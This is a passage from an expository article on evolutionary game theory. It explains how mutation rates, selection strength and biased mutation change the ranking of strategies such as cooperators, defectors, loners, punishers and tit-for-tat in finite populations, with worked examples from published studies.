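For any game between A and B with loners added in this way, A has the larger L if

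a − d > 2(c + d − a − b).

In the example, the left side is 8 and the right side is 4. Cooperators benefit from earning much more among themselves than defectors do. This advantage no longer matters when mutation is frequent, because everybody meets loners equally often and earns nothing from them. Defectors still earn 1 more in each of the other encounters.

Dominated strategies can also matter in infinite populations, though for a different reason. In *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics*, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2011) studied the replicator equation with a small amount of mutation. In their game, the first two strategies earn the same payoff when the third is absent, so without mutation any mixture of the two can persist. With mutation, the population settles at one particular mixture. The third strategy's frequency shrinks to zero along with the mutation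 rate, but the payoffs involving it still affect where that mixture lies, because every other effect on the balance between the first two is also tiny.

Where selection holds a population firmly at an equilibrium, mutation's effect on the ranking vanishes as mutation becomes rare. In an infinite population playing the loner game, rare mutation would leave nearly everybody defecting. Cooperators can be the most common strategy in the Moran process because random drift regularly carries the whole population from one strategy to another.

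The economists' process, in which players switch to the best reply and only mutation is random, is more sensitive still. Kim and Wong (2010), in *Long-run equilibria with dominated strategies*, proved that adding a single suitable strategy can make any strict equilibrium the long-run outcome, even if every original strategy dominates the new one. (In a strict equilibrium, each player would lose by switching.)

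In that process, the population of 100 in the running game spends almost all its time at all-A, because leaving all-B takes 26 mutations and leaving all-A takes 75. Adding a third strategy, Z, can reverse this. Z earns nothing against A or B and −1 against itself, while B earns 1,000 against Z and A earns nothing against Z. One Z mutant in an all-A population then makes B the best reply for everyone else, since a B player would average about 12 and an A player averages just under 5. If all players update at once, nearly all of them switch to B and the last one follows. Leaving all-A now takes one mutation while leaving all-B still takes 26, so the long-run outcome becomes all-B.

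### Six orderings from one payoff table

In another of their examples, Antal and colleagues leave one payoff open, called λ:

| | against S1 | against S2 | against S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 earns | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| S2 earns | 0 | λ | 8 |
| S3 earns | 0 | 7 | 9 |

For λ below 7, S3 does at least as well as S2 against every opponent. Once S2 is gone, S1 beats S3. Classical game theory therefore predicts that everybody will end up playing S1, and S1 is also the only stable outcome of the replicator equation.

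With λ = 4.6, the values of L are 0.47, 0.07 and −0.53 for S1, S2 and S3, and the values of H are −0.07, −0.53 and 0.60. As Nu increases, the strategies pass each other and the neutral share of 1/3 as follows:

| Nu | Order of abundance |
|---|---|
| below 0.125 | S1 > S2 > 1/3 > S3 |
| 0.125 to 0.53 | S1 > 1/3 > S2 > S3 |
| 0.53 to 0.89 | S1 > 1/3 > S3 > S2 |
| 0.89 to 1.5 | S1 > S3 > 1/3 > S2 |
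| 1.5 to 7 | S3 > S1 > 1/3 > S2 |
| above 7 | S3 > 1/3 > S1 > S2 |

These are the paper's six orderings, which include the position of 1/3. The strategies themselves appear in only three different orders. S3 goes from last to first even though the payoffs don't change. It earns 7 against S2, while S1 earns nothing, so S3 benefits when mutation keeps S2 in the population. When mutation is rare, S1 and S3 usually meet without S2 present, and S1 wins.

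Three strategies can be ranked in six orders, and one or two strategies can have abundances above 1/3, so there are twelve possible arrangements. All twelve occur in this game for some combination of λ and Nu. The regions where they occur meet at λ = 16/3 and Nu = 1.5, where the three abundances are equal.

Antal and colleagues simulated the game with λ = 4.6, N = 30 and δ = 0.003 and found excellent agreement with the formula, even though its derivation assumes a large population. The three strategies differ only slightly in abundance. At Nu = 3, the formula gives 0.334 for S1, 0.331 for S2 and 0.335 for S3. At Nu = 30, u is 1 and all three abundances are exactly 1/3.

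### Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation

The third example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma among unconditional cooperators, who always help, unconditional defectors, who never do, and tit-for-tat players. Each round is a donation game with a benefit larger than the cost. With m rounds per encounter, the thresholds for the benefit-to-cost ratio are simple fractions. Tit-for-tat overtakes defection, for instance, when the ratio exceeds (2m + 1)/(m − 1). For ten rounds, the thresholds are:

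| What happens as the ratio rises | Rare mutation | Frequent mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat rises above 1/3 | 1.22 | 1.33 |
| Tit-for-tat overtakes defection | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Defection falls below 1/3 | 3.44 | 2.83 |
| Unconditional cooperation overtakes defection | 5.67 | 3.33 |
| Unconditional cooperation rises above 1/3 | never | 4.33 |

The order of tit-for-tat and defection depends only on the benefit-to-cost ratio, because their L values are equal at the same ratio as their H values. Unconditional cooperation does not rank above tit-for-tat at any mutation rate.

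When mutation is rare, unconditional cooperators face one rival strategy at a time. They lose to defectors and tie with tit-for-tat players, with whom they cooperate in every round, so their L is negative however large the benefit is. When mutation is frequent, defectors can't take over, and about a third of a cooperator's opponents play tit-for-tat. With a benefit of 6 and a cost of 1, an unconditional cooperator facing an even mixture of the three strategies earns 3 per round on average, a defector 2.2 and a tit-for-tat player 3.3. The defector gains a lot from unconditional cooperators but little from tit-for-tat players, who stop helping after the first round.

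At this ratio, the abundance of unconditional cooperation exceeds 1/3 once Nu is above 4, but only slightly. With N = 100, δ = 0.001 and payoffs averaged over the rounds, it peaks near Nu = 10, at about 0.0002 above 1/3. I read this as a result about the direction of selection, since an effect that small has no practical importance for the number of cooperators.

Frequent mutation can also make cooperative behaviour harder to sustain. *Evolutionary Kuramoto dynamics* models neurons as players who can pay a cost to communicate and whose activity can be in different phases. When mutation is rare, communication succeeds if its benefit between players in the same phase is more than twice the cost. When mutation is frequent and selection is weak, the average benefit over all phases must exceed twice the cost. This is harder to achieve because players then meet partners in every phase, including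 some with whom communication brings little benefit.

### Larger groups and structured populations

Gokhale and Traulsen extended the method to encounters between more than two players. For three players, the condition becomes

L_k + Nu × M_k + (Nu)² × H_k > 0,

with new definitions of L_k and H_k and a middle term M_k. Each additional player adds another middle term and requires tracing the ancestry of one more individual. To test the three-player formula at N = 30 and δ = 0.003, they averaged 20,000 simulations of two million steps each, and the results agreed well with it.

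In one model, bacteria need two enzymes to obtain a resource worth 1. One strain makes the first enzyme at a cost of 0.6, another makes the second at a cost of 0.2, and freeloaders make neither. Bacteria of the same strain share the cost when they meet. In groups of three, freeloaders are the most common when mutation is rare, but the strain that makes the second enzyme overtakes them at Nu ≈ 1.3.

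Gokhale and Traulsen report that freeloaders lead at every mutation rate when bacteria meet in pairs, but their payoffs imply that the cheaper producers take the lead at Nu = 1.8. Freeloaders have L = 0.4 and H = 0, while the cheaper producers have L = 0.1 and H = 0.17. The result is easy to check for frequent mutation, because freeloaders earn nothing in pairs and the cheaper producers earn 0.17 on average against an even mixture.

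Population structure changes how much each payoff comparison counts. In two-player games with any number of strategies, two coefficients that don't depend on the payoffs are enough to describe this effect under weak selection. They are hard to calculate in general, but *Impact of migration on the multi-strategy selection in finite group-structured populations* gives exact values for populations divided into groups, under both the Moran process and Wright's model. *When groups attract* (2026) develops a similar first-order calculation for hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two individuals, and lets the rule for copying others evolve along with the strategy.

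In *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, Chen, Chen and Fu (2026) gave each individual two inherited traits. Each individual plays two games, one with those who share its first trait and one with those who share its second. Fitness depends on the total payoff from both games, but under weak selection each game has its own condition for cooperation.

In a donation game with very many possible traits, where strategies and traits both mutate at a scaled rate of 1, selection favours cooperation only if the benefit exceeds 3.5 times the cost. Raising the scaled mutation rate of strategies to 10 raises that threshold to 12.8, because individuals who share a trait are then less likely to share a strategy. If the benefit is five times the cost, selection therefore favours cooperation at the lower rate and opposes it at the higher one.

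## Do the results survive stronger selection and unequal mutation?

Conditions L and H, which rank three or more strategies, assume that selection is weak and that a mutant is equally likely to play any strategy. If either assumption fails, a different strategy can rank first.

In the game with loners, making selection ten times stronger changes the most common strategy from cooperation to defection. With N = 100, rare mutation and δ = 0.001, cooperators make up 37% and defectors 36%. With δ = 0.01 and exponential fitness, defectors make up 60%, cooperators 32% and loners 8%. Under stronger selection the population rarely consists entirely of loners, so the cooperators' advantage against loners matters less than their direct contest with defectors, which defectors win.

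### When stronger selection changes the order

With two strategies that meet in pairs, the order stays the same at every selection strength, both for copying processes and for the Moran process with exponential fitness. Wu, García and colleagues (2013) found in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* that this doesn't generally hold for larger groups or more strategies.

For two strategies in larger groups, the answer depends on the copying rule. When mutation is rare, ρ_A/ρ_B determines which strategy is more common. Under the Fermi rule, this ratio is e raised to the power δ × [D(1) + D(2) + … + D(N − 1)], where D(i) is A's payoff advantage when there are i A players. The sum doesn't depend on δ, so stronger selection can't change which strategy is more common. Wu and colleagues also tested a rule based on the error function, whose curve looks much like the Fermi curve. Under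 strong selection, this rule weights payoff differences roughly by their squares, so a few large differences can outweigh many small ones and reverse the order.

Suppose that in a three-player game A earns 1.8 less than B if both other players choose A, and 1 more otherwise. In a large population, A's advantage at frequency x is 1 − 2.8x², which averages about 0.07 over all frequencies. With rare mutation, A is therefore more common at every selection strength under the Fermi rule. Under the error-function rule, A is more common when selection is weak, but B is more common when it is strong, because A's losses at high frequencies are larger than its gains elsewhere.

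With three strategies the order can change under the ordinary Moran process. The example from Wu and colleagues is a public goods game in groups of five. Cooperators pay 1 into a pot, which triples and is then shared equally among all five players. Defectors pay nothing but take their share. Punishers contribute like cooperators, and also pay 0.3 for each defector in the group to fine that defector 1. The population size is 100 and mutation is rare. Calculating the long-run shares from the fixation probabilities, with exponential fitness, gives:

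| δ | Cooperators | Defectors | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32.9% | 32.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.01 | 29.3% | 28.5% | 42.2% |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 71.6% | 23.1% |

Defectors move from last in the ranking to first. At δ = 0.1 they almost never take over a population of punishers directly. But punishers and cooperators earn the same when there are no defectors to fine, so cooperators can replace punishers by drift, and a single defector then has about a 4% chance of taking over. Punishers do worse than defectors until they make up about 31% of the population, so a single punisher has only about a 0.25% chance of replacing the defectors.

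### How common are such changes?

To estimate this, Wu and colleagues drew two million random payoff tables for each number of strategies from three to nine. They used the Fermi rule, a population of 30 and rare mutation, and increased the selection strength from zero to the largest value their computer could handle. The order changed at least once in about a quarter of the games with three strategies, more than half of those with four, and nearly all of those with eight. The results were similar whether the payoffs were drawn from a normal or a uniform distribution.

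These figures count any two strategies changing places, including two near the bottom. Some changes may occur only under very strong selection. And the games researchers study are not random tables, so a quarter isn't the chance that a particular published result will fail. Still, the figures rise with the number of strategies, which is a good reason to distrust a weak-selection ranking of eight or more strategies when selection may not be weak.

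The ranking of strategies by abundance can also change at intermediate selection strengths, so checking both extremes isn't enough. Wu and colleagues proved that in a large enough population, for any intermediate selection strength, there is a three-strategy game in which two strategies swap ranks at that strength, even though all three are equally common in the limits of zero and infinite selection. In one of their random games, the ranking changed four times as selection increased.

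Two-strategy models can be more robust. In simulations from *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020), the qualitative conclusions from weak selection still held as selection increased. When a strategy's abundance was above 1/2, stronger selection raised it further. Conclusions that assumed rare mutation were less robust.

### Keeping Nδ fixed as the population grows

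*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Wang and Durrett, 2018), a later paper with the same title, analyzes the problem mathematically by setting the selection strength to c/N and letting N grow with c fixed. This avoids choosing between the two orders of limits. For the Moran process, c is Nδ. The fixation probabilities become integrals that a computer can evaluate for any c, and simple formulas give the ranking when c is very small or very large.

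One of their examples is a version of rock-paper-scissors:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 earns | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Strategy 2 earns | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 earns | 4 | −1 | 0 |

Strategy 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. When c is small, the pairwise comparisons in L rank strategy 3 first, then 2, then 1. When c is large, losing strategies almost never take over, so the population cycles, with each strategy replaced by the one that beats it. The speed of each replacement depends on what a lone mutant earns against the residents, which is 4 in an all-1 population, 1 in an all-2 population and 2 in an all-3 population.

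The time spent at each strategy is inversely proportional to these numbers, which gives shares of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. Strategy 2 now leads because the mutant that replaces it has the smallest advantage. The lead changes at c ≈ 2. With δ = 0.001, strategy 3 would lead in populations well below 2,000 and strategy 2 in populations well above that.

The ranking of the strategies differs between small and large c in four of the paper's five examples. In two of those four, the same strategy ranks first in both cases, and only the second and third strategies swap places. Wang and Durrett say that earlier simulations by Wu and colleagues found changes in about 45% of games, but Wu and colleagues report changes in about a quarter of games with three strategies.

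### Unequal mutation between two strategies

Equal mutation is also a strong assumption. In genetics, one type may be several mutations away from another. In cultural evolution, people may prefer to try strategies that are easy, safe or similar to what they already do. García and Traulsen (2012) showed in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* that such differences matter even when mutation is very rare.

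Let μ_AB be the probability that an A player's offspring plays B, and μ_BA the probability of the opposite switch. When both are small, the population moves from all-B to all-A at a rate proportional to μ_BA × ρ_A, and back at a rate proportional to μ_AB × ρ_B. With exponential fitness and a large population, A is therefore more common if

(δN/2)(a + b − c − d) > ln(μ_AB/μ_BA).

With equal mutation the right-hand side is zero, which leaves risk dominance. At any finite selection strength, a large enough mutation bias can reverse the order, whatever the payoffs are. But the bias enters only through its logarithm, so it has to be enormous when selection is strong. In the running game with N = 100, these are the biases towards B that would cancel A's advantage:

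| δ | μ_AB/μ_BA |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | about 16,000 |

Under weak selection, the prediction that A is more common fails if A players' offspring switch even 10% more often than B players' offspring. A mutation bias that small would be easy to miss in a real population.

### Handling a fixed bias by duplicating strategies

The formulas for L and H still work if mutants are more likely to adopt some strategies than others, as long as the parent's strategy doesn't affect these probabilities. Antal and colleagues suggest listing each strategy in the payoff table several times, in proportion to how often mutants adopt it, so that a uniform choice from the longer list reproduces the bias. For example, a strategy that mutants adopt 37% of the time gets 37 of 100 places.

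Suppose that mutants in the running game choose A with probability 1/5 and B with probability 4/5. The table then has one copy of A and four identical copies of B. In a neutral population, each of the five entries has an average share of 1/5, so A's abundance is 1/5 and B's is 4/5. We should therefore compare A's abundance with 1/5 to see whether selection favours A. If we used the usual benchmark of 1/n, which is 1/2 here, we would confuse the effect of biased mutation with that of selection.

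For the five-entry table, L_A is 1.6 and H_A is −0.16, so selection raises A above its neutral share when Nu is below 10 and lowers it when Nu is above 10. This reversal couldn't happen in a two-strategy game with equal mutation. It happens here because frequent mutation keeps A near 20% of the population, below its balance point of 25%, so A players earn less than B players most of the time.

A can also benefit from selection and still be much rarer than the other strategy. With N = 100, δ = 0.001 and rare mutation, A's abundance is about 21.6%, compared with 20% without selection.

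### When some strategies are hard to reach

Duplicating strategies doesn't help when the possible mutants depend on the parent. García and Traulsen studied this case in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with eight strategies. Each strategy specifies whether to cooperate in the first round, after the opponent cooperates, and after the opponent defects. In one version of the model, a mutant can play any of the other seven strategies. In the other, a mutation changes one of the three choices, so each strategy has only three possible mutants.

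Both versions use the Moran process with exponential fitness and rare mutation. When all seven mutants are possible, tit-for-tat is the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths, and unconditional defection leads only when selection is very strong. When only three mutants are possible, defection overtakes tit-for-tat under much weaker selection, and the population spends less time cooperating. García and Traulsen checked the calculations with simulations, averaging 500 runs per point. The pattern of mutation also affected how common each strategy was in simulations with a higher mutation rate.

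Part of the explanation is that tit-for-tat differs from unconditional defection in two of the three choices, so a population of defectors needs two mutations to produce a tit-for-tat player. One route goes through a strategy that defects first and then copies the opponent. Among defectors, this strategy always defects too, so it can spread only by drift. The other route goes through a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects, which loses a little to defectors in the first round.

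In this example, each mutation is as likely as its reverse, so the neutral benchmark is still 1/8 for each of the eight strategies. But the benchmark for cooperation depends on which strategies are included. In the familiar set of tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, two of the three strategies always cooperate with their own kind, so a neutral population with rare mutation would spend two thirds of its time fully cooperating. With all eight strategies, it would spend a quarter of its time doing so.

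García and Traulsen also added loners to the public goods game with punishment, and made mutations from loners to the other strategies rarer by some factor. Loners receive a fixed payoff, and may avoid the game because playing it is risky. Under very strong selection, the rare-mutation calculation simplifies to four facts:

- Defectors always take over from cooperators, and loners always take over from defectors.
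- A single cooperator or punisher takes over from loners half the time. It has nobody to play with at first and earns the same as a loner, but once there are two of them they do better.
- Cooperators and punishers replace each other only by drift, with probability 1/N.
- No other takeover occurs.

With equal mutation and N = 100, these probabilities imply that the population is all-punisher 94% of the time. If mutations away from loners are a hundred times rarer, it is all-loner 65% of the time and all-punisher 33%. At this population size, the population is all-loner more than half the time once those mutations are more than 53 times rarer. It still leaves the all-loner state in the same way, but the necessary mutant takes much longer to appear.

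### Mutation and selection together

In the public goods game, when a large population has equal numbers of cooperators, defectors and punishers, a defector gains 0.4 by not contributing but loses about 1.33 to fines. A punisher loses about 0.4 by fining others. Cooperators are not fined and do not fine others, so they earn the most. Very frequent mutation keeps the population near this even mixture, so cooperators are the most common. Antal and colleagues argue that the condition for frequent mutation, H, remains valid under strong selection if u is close to 1, because most offspring then take a random strategy.

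Cooperators, defectors and punishers can each be the most common, depending on the mutation rate and selection strength. Nowak describes an earlier study of the same three types by Traulsen and colleagues, in which most players defected when mutation was rare and cooperators prevailed when it was common.

In direct reciprocity, cooperation can peak when both mutation and selection are intermediate. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) found that intermediate mutation rates helped cooperation in populations of 100 and 200. Nowak's August 2026 study simulated populations of up to 100,000, varying the mutation probability μ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ and the selection strength β from 0.1 to 10,000.

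In the main model, which isn't a Moran process, every individual updates at the same time. Each either adopts a random new strategy or compares payoffs with one other individual and perhaps copies it. A strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nowak got similar results from a version in which one individual updates at a time.

Recall that in a donation game with a high cost, a population of 1,000 cooperated nearly all the time at intermediate mutation rates. The cost there was 0.95, for a benefit of 1, and β was 100. At β = 0.1 there was practically no cooperation at any population size. Very strong selection didn't help either, because it made populations of defectors harder to leave. These are the mutation probabilities above which a population of 1,000 cooperated most of the time:

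| Selection strength β | Mutation probability μ |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | about 0.0008 |
| 10,000 | about 0.006 |

At each selection strength, cooperation broke down again when mutation became too frequent. In the population of 100, cooperation was highest near μ = 0.014 at β = 100. At β = 10,000, it never occurred more than about 15% of the time.

The lengths of cooperative and defecting periods help explain the peak. At β = 10, periods of defection lasted on the order of 100,000 generations when mutation was rare but only a few hundred when μ was about 0.005. In the population of 1,000, cooperative periods were longest near μ = 0.0003, at about 50,000 generations, roughly 2.5 times as long as with very rare mutation. In the population of 100, mutation only shortened cooperative periods.

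Larger populations consistently did better. With the cost raised to 0.99, cooperation failed below about 2,500 individuals and rose to 91% at 100,000.

These results don't test the weak-selection formulas, because even the smallest population and the weakest selection give Nβ = 10, and cooperation peaks at a far higher value. The results also depend on the pattern of mutation. Nowak's mutants are more likely to have probabilities close to 0 or 1, because most of the effective strategies are there. When mutants came from a uniform distribution instead, far fewer games reached the highest possible payoff. This bias toward 0 and 1 increased cooperation, whereas García and Traulsen's restricted mutations reduced it, so unequal mutation doesn't consistently help or harm cooperators.

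### When individuals compare their own options

Cooperation doesn't peak at an intermediate mutation rate in every process. In *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) studied players who don't copy each other. At each step, one player compares its payoff with what it would have earned from its other action, and switches with a probability given by the Fermi rule. A mutation makes the player take an action regardless of payoffs.

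Their exact results hold at any selection strength, but only for additive games, in which the gain from switching strategies doesn't depend on what others do. The donation game is additive because helping reduces the helper's payoff by the same amount whether or not the other player helps. The game in the running example isn't additive, since switching from B to A gains 3 against an A player and loses 1 against a B player.

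Let Φ be the probability that a player would cooperate without mutation, and suppose that mutation leads to cooperation with probability μ_C and to defection with probability μ_D. In the long run, the player cooperates with probability

(1 − μ_C − μ_D)Φ + μ_C.

In one of the paper's examples, two players have helping costs of 0.6 and 0.1, with β = 5, μ_C = 0.05 and μ_D = 0.15. The player with the higher cost cooperates 8.8% of the time, and the other cooperates 35.2% of the time.

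If the two mutation probabilities are equal, cooperation moves linearly from Φ towards 1/2 as mutation increases, so mutation can't produce a peak in between or change which action a player takes more often. Biased mutation can change which action is more frequent. With μ_C = 0.15, μ_D = 0.05 and β = 5, a player cooperates more than half the time if helping costs less than about 0.05, even though defecting always gives a higher payoff.

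The results differ from Nowak's because strategies spread differently. Foster and colleagues show that in an additive game the players' actions are independent in the long run, so one player's mutation doesn't affect another's choice. In direct reciprocity, one mutant can change what everyone else earns, and others can copy the mutant.

### Do people explore often?

In cultural evolution, the mutation rate is how often people try a strategy without copying it from somebody successful. Allen et al. (2012) write that mutation between cooperation and defection may be quite rare in genetic evolution, but that such exploration may be substantial in cultural evolution. They cite work by Traulsen and colleagues from 2009 and 2010.

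Even a modest exploration rate rules out the rare-mutation approximation, which in a neutral population of 100 holds only if no more than about one update in 5,000 is a random choice. If people explored in 1% of their updates, Nu would already be 1. It therefore makes sense to calculate results for models of social learning across a range of mutation rates instead of assuming the rare-mutation limit.

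The assumption of weak selection needs separate evidence, even if exploration is frequent. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) cites experiments suggesting that people may respond only weakly to payoffs when they change strategy, but adds that it was unclear how much their choices differ from random ones. In a large population, even a weak individual response may be too strong for the formulas to apply.

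An exploration rate also doesn't show which strategies people try. If they mostly try cheap, safe or familiar ones, it is wrong to assume equal mutation, however often they explore. To choose a realistic mutation pattern, an experimenter would have to record which strategies people switch from and to, as well as how often they switch.
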